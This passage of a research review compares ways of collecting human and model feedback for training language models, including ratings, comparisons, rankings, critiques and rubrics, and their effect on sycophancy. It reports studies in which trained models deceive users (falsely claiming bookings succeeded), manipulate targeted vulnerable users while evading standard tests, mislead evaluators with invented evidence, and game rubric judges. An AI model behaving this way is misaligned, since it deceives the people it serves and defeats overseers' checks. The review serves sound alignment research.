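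| Judge | Deceptive pairs: separate scores | Deceptive pairs: pairwise | Deceptive pairs: combined | Ordinary pairs: separate scores | Ordinary pairs: pairwise | Ordinary pairs: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

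Separate scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the deceptive pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. Ties cannot explain its advantage on the deceptive pairs, because the researchers used weighted averages for those. This advantage is the best evidence that separate scoring gave these judges some protection.

They used the plain scores for the ordinary pairs, so ties probably exaggerate the advantage of pairwise comparison. Using weighted averages, Wang and colleagues found a gap of only about 3 points for GPT-4o on MT-Bench, compared with 17 here, but they included only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous.

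All these judges are several generations old. Pairwise comparison's disadvantage on the deceptive pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent for the strongest current models.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway. Most of these errors therefore came from giving more weight to the answer's surface appeal than to a flaw the judge had already identified.

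The combined method raised pairwise accuracy on the deceptive pairs for all four judges. When GPT-4o mini wrote about each answer in turn with both in view, its accuracy was 68.7%, almost the same as for plain comparison. Its accuracy rose to 78.1% when it saw only one answer during each analysis. GPT-4o did equally well either way. A developer could try the same procedure with people by having annotators write a short note on each answer while the other is hidden.

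With separate scoring, the four judges still failed on 12 to 48% of the deceptive pairs, and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance. As in the flu example, a judge who sees only one answer may not notice what it leaves out.

Liu and colleagues' LLM judges also had trouble with omissions. When they saw one answer at a time and had to say what was wrong with it, the best of the four judges reported in the paper caught 64% of answers that neglected something the user had said. Two human annotators doing the same task each caught 94%. The test included only 36 such answers, but the gap is large. Part of the difficulty with separate evaluation may therefore come from the LLM judges, and people may have less trouble with it.

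### Circular verdicts and longer lists

A judge who compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible for a judge who gives each answer one fixed score. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. On different data, Wang and colleagues found them in 2 to 3% of cases with GPT-4o and 22 to 23% with a small Llama model. Most of these cycles came from near-ties. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both presentation orders before picking a winner reduced the rates to below 1% for GPT-4o and 2 to 4% for the Llama model.

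The other answers on a list can also change a verdict, contrary to the Plackett-Luce model. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 judges rank answers A and B together with a third answer, then swapped the third answer for a different one. When the third answer was listed last, the order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger. When it was listed first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may have happened only because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output. Replacing the third answer with a paraphrase would have shown how many.

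Position also matters in longer lists. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers at once, either directly or after comparing every pair in writing. Direct ranking was more accurate, putting 86.8% of MT-Bench pairs in the right order, against 83.7% when GPT-4o compared pairs first. But direct ranking was also more affected by position, and tended to favour earlier answers. The effect was small, with a correlation between position and verdict of 0.06 on MT-Bench and 0.12 on another dataset. Shuffling the answers keeps this bias from favouring any one model.

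Direct ranking was about as accurate as GPT-4o's pairwise choices and needed far fewer prompts. Ranking six answers directly takes one prompt, while comparing each of the 15 possible pairs in both orders takes 30.

*Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats for judging images. Several models rebuilt mobile apps from screenshots, and an LLM judge that can read images assessed how closely each copy matched the original. When the judge ranked the copies in a list, shuffling the list left about 91% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.82). Pairwise comparisons showed position bias 23.3% of the time, and close candidates always tied when the judge scored them separately. The test covered only three screens and five models, so these percentages are rough.

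Their check on whether a judge is really comparing the items is more useful. They hid the original screenshot among the copies and discarded any ranking that didn't put it first. With six copies and the original, a judge ranking at random would pass one time in seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost every time, but GPT-5.1 passed only about 35% of the time, often because it identified the original and didn't treat it as a real candidate.

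Developers could plant a known best answer in a list of texts in the same way. To detect a shortcut as well as carelessness, they could make the planted answer plain and correct and list it among flattering but wrong answers.

### People and models judging the same altered answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human and model preferences on the same altered answers. They tested extra length, jargon, list formatting, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the judges compared the two versions. Because the same model wrote both versions, better prose was less likely to decide the outcome than in Tripathi and colleagues' test.

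For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. They could also choose a tie. The judges were crowd workers, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The table compares the human judges with four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data. The human percentages exclude ties and split votes.

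| Added feature | People who preferred it | Reward models that preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

People mostly rejected the longer version, unlike the lawyers in the earlier experiment. Here the added words were deliberate padding, and the answers were short enough to read in full.

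The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, and so captured only a small part of people's dislike of it. List formatting may not be a shortcut if readers find lists easier to use.

Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. Replacing human annotators with such judges could therefore produce a more sycophantic policy.

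The human figure of 50% probably understates how well agreement works on real users. The researchers generated questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so the crowd workers were reading agreement with someone else's view rather than their own. Agreeing with an opinion may also do less harm than confirming a false belief about antibiotics.

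Similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models preferred the agreeable version nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

These reward models scored each answer separately but still gave the padded one the higher score 60% of the time. They had been trained on comparisons, and their scores are fine-grained enough that two answers almost never tie.

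The training data contained traces of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. But in the controlled test, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, writers who know the subject often use technical terms, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms instead of the knowledge.

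Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra length, jargon or vagueness. Afterwards, the reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, jargon about 23% and vagueness 38.5%, all closer to the human figures than before. The same method also made the reward models choose sycophantic answers less often, though they already chose them less often than people did. The models' disagreement with people on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which could be due to chance.

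## Models trained on different kinds of feedback

Two feedback formats that lead judges to different judgments may still produce similar models, because training pools thousands of labels. Optimization can also enlarge a small bias, so formats with similar labels may produce different models. Bansal and colleagues' best-of-64 test gave a first indication that the format matters after training, but its training labels came from GPT-3.5 rather than people. Nvidia later ran a larger test with human labels.

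### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences. For each of about 10,000 prompts, three to five annotators judged two answers. Each annotator first scored both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, with no option for a tie, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification.

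The paper's introduction describes the ratings as individual, but annotators saw both answers when they scored them. The study therefore compares two ways of recording a judgment when annotators see the same thing. It can't show whether scoring each answer on its own would train a better or worse model.

Scores and choices from the same sitting naturally agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may reflect the guidelines, which told annotators to pick the shorter answer when all else was equal. The second answer did better than the first by 5.1 percentage points in the choices and 5.4 in the scores. Either it was better more often, or its position helped it about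 equally in both formats.

To filter the comparisons, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs with widely spread verdicts and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though discarding disagreement is bound to raise it. The filter removes many random errors, but it keeps any pair on which the same confident tone misled all the annotators.

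They then trained reward models from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench. The last column gives accuracy on its Chat-Hard category, which includes LLMBar's deceptive pairs.

| Training data | Method | Overall score | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings | Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
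| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Scaled, with weights pushed further in the same direction | 94.1 | 85.7 |
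| Justifications | Up to three per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Justifications | One per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Justifications | Up to three, without swapped copies of each pair | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Justifications | Opening verdict only, without the explanation | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| Choice alone | Same method as for justifications | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The scaled method multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so one "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The margin method, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the scores for stronger preferences. If annotators call an answer much better and the reward model correctly scores it 1 point higher, the scaled loss is 0.94 but the margin loss is 2.13, so the margin method penalises a correct prediction quite heavily.

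The best model trained on ratings alone beat the best one trained on comparisons alone by 0.3 points, or roughly nine of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, which makes small gaps even harder to interpret. Making good use of preference strength in the loss mattered more than the feedback format and added 1.2 points. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which ignores preference strength, was weakest on Chat-Hard, the category most relevant to shortcuts, where it scored 80.3 against 84.2 for training on helpfulness ratings.

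Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best. To check whether the second round of training alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues replaced the real comparisons with pairs made from the ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than with ratings alone, so the annotators' choices had added information.

The models trained on justifications did worst, behind those trained only on which answer was chosen. They had to read both answers and write a comparison before naming a winner, whereas the other reward models only had to score each answer. The result rests on only about 6,600 free-form examples, so it is weak evidence about other uses of written feedback, such as rubric rewards.

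### What the policies learned

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, once on the real comparisons and once on pairs made from the ratings. An LLM judge then compared the policies' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for answer length.

| | Starting model | Pairs made from ratings | Real comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 38.1% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
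| Arena Hard win rate | 55.7% | 47.7% | 52.8% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,729 | 1,609 | 1,502 |

In this case, a difference between formats remained after training. The 7.8-point gap on AlpacaEval is more than three times its standard error, although the figures come from one selected run per dataset. But the converted pairs kept only the order of the scores, and the real comparisons were heavily filtered. A policy trained against the rating-based reward model might have done better.

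To counter several shortcuts, the guidelines required annotators to penalise unnecessary length, look up facts they were unsure of, and prefer an answer that challenges a false premise. For the flu request, that last rule favours A over B. An LLM classified only 1.4% of the annotators' justifications as mentioning agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style. This is weak evidence that sycophancy had little influence, since people seldom write that they chose an answer because it was flattering.

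Even with these guidelines, the strongest policy wrote answers 27% longer than the starting model's. It was trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model that scored 94.1. Its length-corrected win rate also rose to 57.6%, so the extra text was probably not all padding. None of the tests measured how often the policies agreed with users' mistakes.

### Simulated feedback of six kinds

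Simulations let researchers compare more formats under controlled conditions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used a program with access to the true reward, instead of a human judge, to generate feedback for ten control tasks: six with simulated walking or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic.

| Feedback type | What the simulated judge supplied |
|---|---|
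| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches was better |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a given stretch |
| Description | A value for a type of situation and action |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such types was better |

For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, then trained a policy against it. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the simulated swimmer. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well its policy would perform, which is another reason to test policies as well as reward models.

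The researchers then added random noise to the rewards behind the feedback. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. Moderate noise occasionally improved a policy, particularly with corrections. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type for the simulated half-cheetah, but was no better than the average type for the simulated walker.

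Descriptions gave the reward model information that people could not easily provide. The program grouped similar situations and actions and supplied the average true reward for each group, whereas a rating covered up to 50 steps, and the reward model had to infer which steps were good. To provide similar descriptions, a chatbot annotator would have to assign an accurate value to a category such as "answers that correct a medical error in the second sentence".

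The simulated judges also lacked the weaknesses that make feedback formats differ in practice. Their errors were random, while real judges share a preference for answers that sound confident or agree with them. They showed no halo effect, no leniency and no drift in how they used the rating scale. The researchers set the noise to a comparable level for every type of feedback, but Shah and colleagues found that people's errors depend on whether they score or compare. The comparisons also left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, where a shortcut is most likely to decide a person's choice. The study challenges the view that comparisons are inherently the best signal for a learning algorithm, but it can't show which format produces the least sycophancy.

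### Training on rankings

OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT mainly to collect comparisons faster. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model's dataset contained about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. The labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

Shuffling the pairs made the reward model overfit because each of nine ranked answers appears in eight pairs, so the model updates on it up to eight times in a single pass and begins to memorise it. Keeping a prompt's pairs together prevented this and also meant running the reward model once per answer instead of once per pair. Lambert points out that averaging the losses also keeps a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

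The instructions to labelers also mattered. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore have ranked a set of answers differently at the two stages, even with the same feedback format.

Training only on order can also cause *reward collapse*, in which the reward model gives every prompt the same spread of rewards. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 4, and a very flexible reward model trains for a long time on one ranking of four answers per prompt. To minimise the average Bradley-Terry loss over the six pairs, it should give the answers rewards of 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. These optimal rewards depend only on the number of answers, so they are the same for every prompt.

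For the flu request, a large gap between the second and third answers makes sense because it separates the correct answers from the false ones. But if a user asks for a cat's name and gets four equally good suggestions, the rewards are still 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. If a slightly friendlier tone lifts one name from third place to second, its reward rises by 1.6 points, as much as it would for correcting the medical error.

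Breaking the ranking into pairs does not prevent the collapse, since the calculation already uses pairs. The collapse is complete only if the reward model fits every ranking as closely as it can, so stopping training early or using inconsistent judges would weaken it. Annotators can supply the missing information by recording how much better each answer is, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did. A developer can also use a different loss for different kinds of prompt, but then has to decide which prompts deserve a wide spread of rewards.

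A policy trained directly on rankings can fail more drastically. *ECHO* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ranked lists of four driving decisions with the Plackett-Luce loss. On 600 new lists, the model put the right option first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote text, almost every sample ended up repeating the fragment "textt". The researchers repeated the training with 17 base models, and 14 collapsed in some way.

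A ranking loss compares the listed answers only with one another, so a policy can rank them correctly while making all of them less likely than nonsense. Pairwise losses such as DPO's allow the same failure, so it is not evidence that lists are worse than pairs. To compare the two fairly, a developer could train one policy on whole rankings and another on the pairs within them, then evaluate both the text each policy generates and how it ranks answers.

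### Training on users' approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect absolute judgments directly from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on simulated feedback of this kind. They used KTO, a method that learns from examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking trips, advice on risky choices, and politics.

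When harmful answers could win over every simulated user, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking setting, where a software error prevented the purchase, it learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, and even a random sample of 1,000 users would have included only about 20 targeted users.

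Adding conventional safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

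All of this happened with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but comparisons would probably not have prevented it, since a user who gives a thumbs up to encouragement would presumably also choose it over a warning. Who gives the feedback matters more here than the format. A policy usually has no information about the hired annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a policy trained on their feedback can learn to treat each one differently.

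The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that a small group of users can be enough to produce the result, and that an average score can fail to reveal it.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training affects real evaluators. Their question-answering models read a story, chose between two answers and argued for their choice. Readers, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, students had ten minutes to test a program.

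The researchers used three training signals. For question answering, one reward model learned from pairwise votes on Arena and another from people's judgments of answers and the arguments for them. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer or program.

| Training signal | Before training | After training |
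|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgments of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The two question-answering reward models had nearly the same effect, which might suggest the feedback format made little difference.

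In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major flaws in the training setup that give a simpler reason for the similarity. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first few hundred during training, so it usually had to guess. The reward models received none of the story and could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

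Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Arena votes, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer model, which reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests with human evaluators. The original researchers replied that many training systems truncate texts, and that hiding the story simulated judges who have no time to check it.

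The evaluators did make mistakes, but this experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It better describes training in which nobody who assigns the reward can check the facts. A different feedback format would not have supplied the missing story, or the knowledge of antibiotics needed to judge the flu request. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems trained on user feedback have shown the problem. But Yang and colleagues' later results suggest that preference training does not always make models more sycophantic.

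### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people from one pool to different feedback formats, gave each format the same budget, and measured sycophancy after training. An experiment that did so could give every group the same prompts and answers, with a false belief in many of the prompts. It could use the three groups proposed earlier for testing confident answers (separate scores, side-by-side scores and choices) and add a fourth that ranks four answers. Comparing separate with side-by-side scores would isolate the effect of seeing answers together, and comparing side-by-side scores with choices would isolate the effect of recording a choice instead of scores.

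Each group should work the same number of paid hours rather than produce the same number of labels, since a ranking takes longer than a thumbs up. The researchers would train a reward model and a policy on each group's feedback, stopping when each policy had moved equally far from the same starting model. They would then use an answer key to count how often each policy confirmed a false belief.

An answer key is important because the annotators might favor the behavior they taught the policy. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. The test would need about 1,400 prompts per policy to reliably distinguish a sycophancy rate of 30% from one of 35%, and several training runs per format so that the results don't depend on one lucky run.

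## Written critiques and rubrics

Written feedback is meant to keep judges from being swayed by tone alone. A judge who picks answer B for the flu request doesn't have to say why. If the judge had to write down each answer's faults, "sounds unsure" would look like a weak complaint about answer C, which is hesitant but correct, and looking for faults in B might turn up its false claim about antibiotics.

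Developers have tried several ways of turning written feedback into a training signal:

- A person reads a critique, often one that a model wrote, and then rates or compares answers as usual.
- A model rewrites the answer to fix the fault, and the policy learns to imitate the new version.
- A reward model takes the critique into account when it scores the answer.
- A judge checks the answer against a rubric, and software adds up the points.

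### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early OpenAI model to criticise summaries. Labelers read a summary of some aspect of a text and listed every fault they could find. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or ignore. Other labelers had planted a flaw in some of the summaries. One said soldiers took a girl's mother, when in the story they took her father. The table gives the results for these misleading summaries.

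| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's critiques helped people find more flaws with hardly any increase in the share of false alarms, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws. On summaries the model had written, labelers found fault with 54% without the critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

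A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. In an earlier test, Saunders and colleagues had people compare two answers, then checked their choices against those of five people working without help. Critiques written by humans made the choices more accurate, but any gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

Evaluators can identify a flaw and still not count it against the answer. One labeler who saw the model's critiques marked the mistake about the girl's mother as critical, then gave the summary 7 out of 7. This may have been a slip, but the LLM judges that Jeong and colleagues studied also often described a flaw correctly and still chose the flawed answer.

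Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of it side by side. OpenAI used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check. The contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was thorough or petty.

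CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented bugs and flagged trivial points much more often than people did. People who edited its critiques made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

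Plausible but empty fault-finding is a shortcut specific to critiques. A critique that lists many problems is more likely to include the real one, and also more likely to include a false one, so a critic rewarded only for catching known bugs could do well by complaining about everything. For the flu request, a critic might object that answer A is "too brief to convey urgency" and "doesn't acknowledge the user's concern". Both complaints sound reasonable, and acting on them would make A more like B.

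McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted mistaken complaints. In a test with known right answers, an early critic did not significantly help contractors decide within 20 minutes which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked.

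OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which can run code and read the whole project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

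Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes on average, while one with a 30% chance loses 3 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks that score code during training, because no engineer has to read them. But they warn that a policy trained too hard against such a checker may become overly cautious. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, so about half the comments seemed worth acting on, though some of those may have been wrong.

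A persuasive critique can mislead its reader. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater given a convincing explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was correct on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of people working alone was correct on 71.3%.

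Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only its search results and quoted evidence helped them when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. But the benefit faded as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. For the flu request, this suggests showing raters a passage about antibiotics and viruses instead of an argument that B is wrong.

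### Training on what people write

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used written feedback to produce better answers for the policy to imitate.

1. A person writes a comment on B, pointing out that it confirms a false belief.
2. A language model writes several new versions of B that respond to the comment.
3. The developer keeps the version that incorporates the most feedback.
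4. Fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to write answers like that version.

A rewrite can produce a correct answer even when a comparison would offer only false ones, such as B and D. In tests on summaries, Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on rewrites beat fine-tuning on summaries written by people. Combining written feedback with comparisons worked better than using either alone. But a rewrite fixes only the faults someone mentions. If the person complains only that B is too long, the policy will learn to imitate a shorter false answer.

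Turning a critique into a score has been less successful. Saunders and colleagues had their model write several critiques of each summary and predict how helpful a person would find them. They counted a summary as bad if its best critique scored high. This method distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones less well than a model that directly predicted whether a summary had a flaw. They suspect that the helpfulness score favoured petty complaints over serious ones. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, reward models trained on written justifications also did worse than those trained only on choices.

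The reason a judge writes down can also differ from the real one. In Wu's experiment, for example, participants defended answers they had rejected. A judge who picks B for its confident tone may write that it is "thorough and well organised". Asking judges to list faults before they choose makes this less likely, though they may already have a favourite.

Explanations can still help correct differences in how people use a rating scale. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), raters labelled answers as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, and explained why. Suppose two raters both note that an answer leaves out a drug's side effects, but one calls this minor and the other major. A language model uses each explanation and a rubric for how much such an omission should matter to give both judgments a similar score. Unlike subtracting each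 rater's average, this method doesn't require raters to judge similar material.

To test the method, three experts rescaled 145 judgments using the same rubric, and their average scores served as the reference. Of the 145, 105 came from the two middle labels, where explanations are more nuanced. The method can adjust for a lenient rater, but not for one who overlooked a fault, because the fault would be missing from that rater's explanation.

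### Adding up the criteria

A rubric produces a number more directly. In the usual method, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras, and common pitfalls. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) advocates a similar approach. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using rubric rewards to allow reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, where software can't check the answer, and to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer in mathematics.

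Adding up points can still favour the wrong answer. Suppose a rubric for the flu request has five criteria, and B's long draft covers most of them.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the false belief | 4 | Yes | No |
| Supplies a message the user can send | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the user's symptoms in the message | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 2 | No | Yes |
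| Thanks the doctor | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

Correcting the belief carries the most weight, but B fails to do so and makes up the loss with easier points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of rubric rewards. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns their points only if it meets all of them. If the first two criteria form a group worth 6 points, A keeps its reward of 0.55 and B's falls to 5/11, or 0.45. The developer still has to know which criteria belong together.

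### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against a rubric for a long time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using an LLM judge to decide which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later checked the same answers against the same criteria.

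Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

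The increase with the weaker judge could have happened even if the policy had stopped finding new tricks. Once genuine improvement slows, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more frequent. But on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, while its scores from the training judge were still rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end.

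Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. The last column shows how each might occur in the flu example.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a correction and a reason, but the answer gives only the correction |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer suggests "asking about other options" and gets credit for saying that antibiotics won't work |
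| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The answer mentions that flu is a virus and gets credit for explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses |

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Even a perfect judge can't reward a quality that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

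The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded additions. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to being accurate or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

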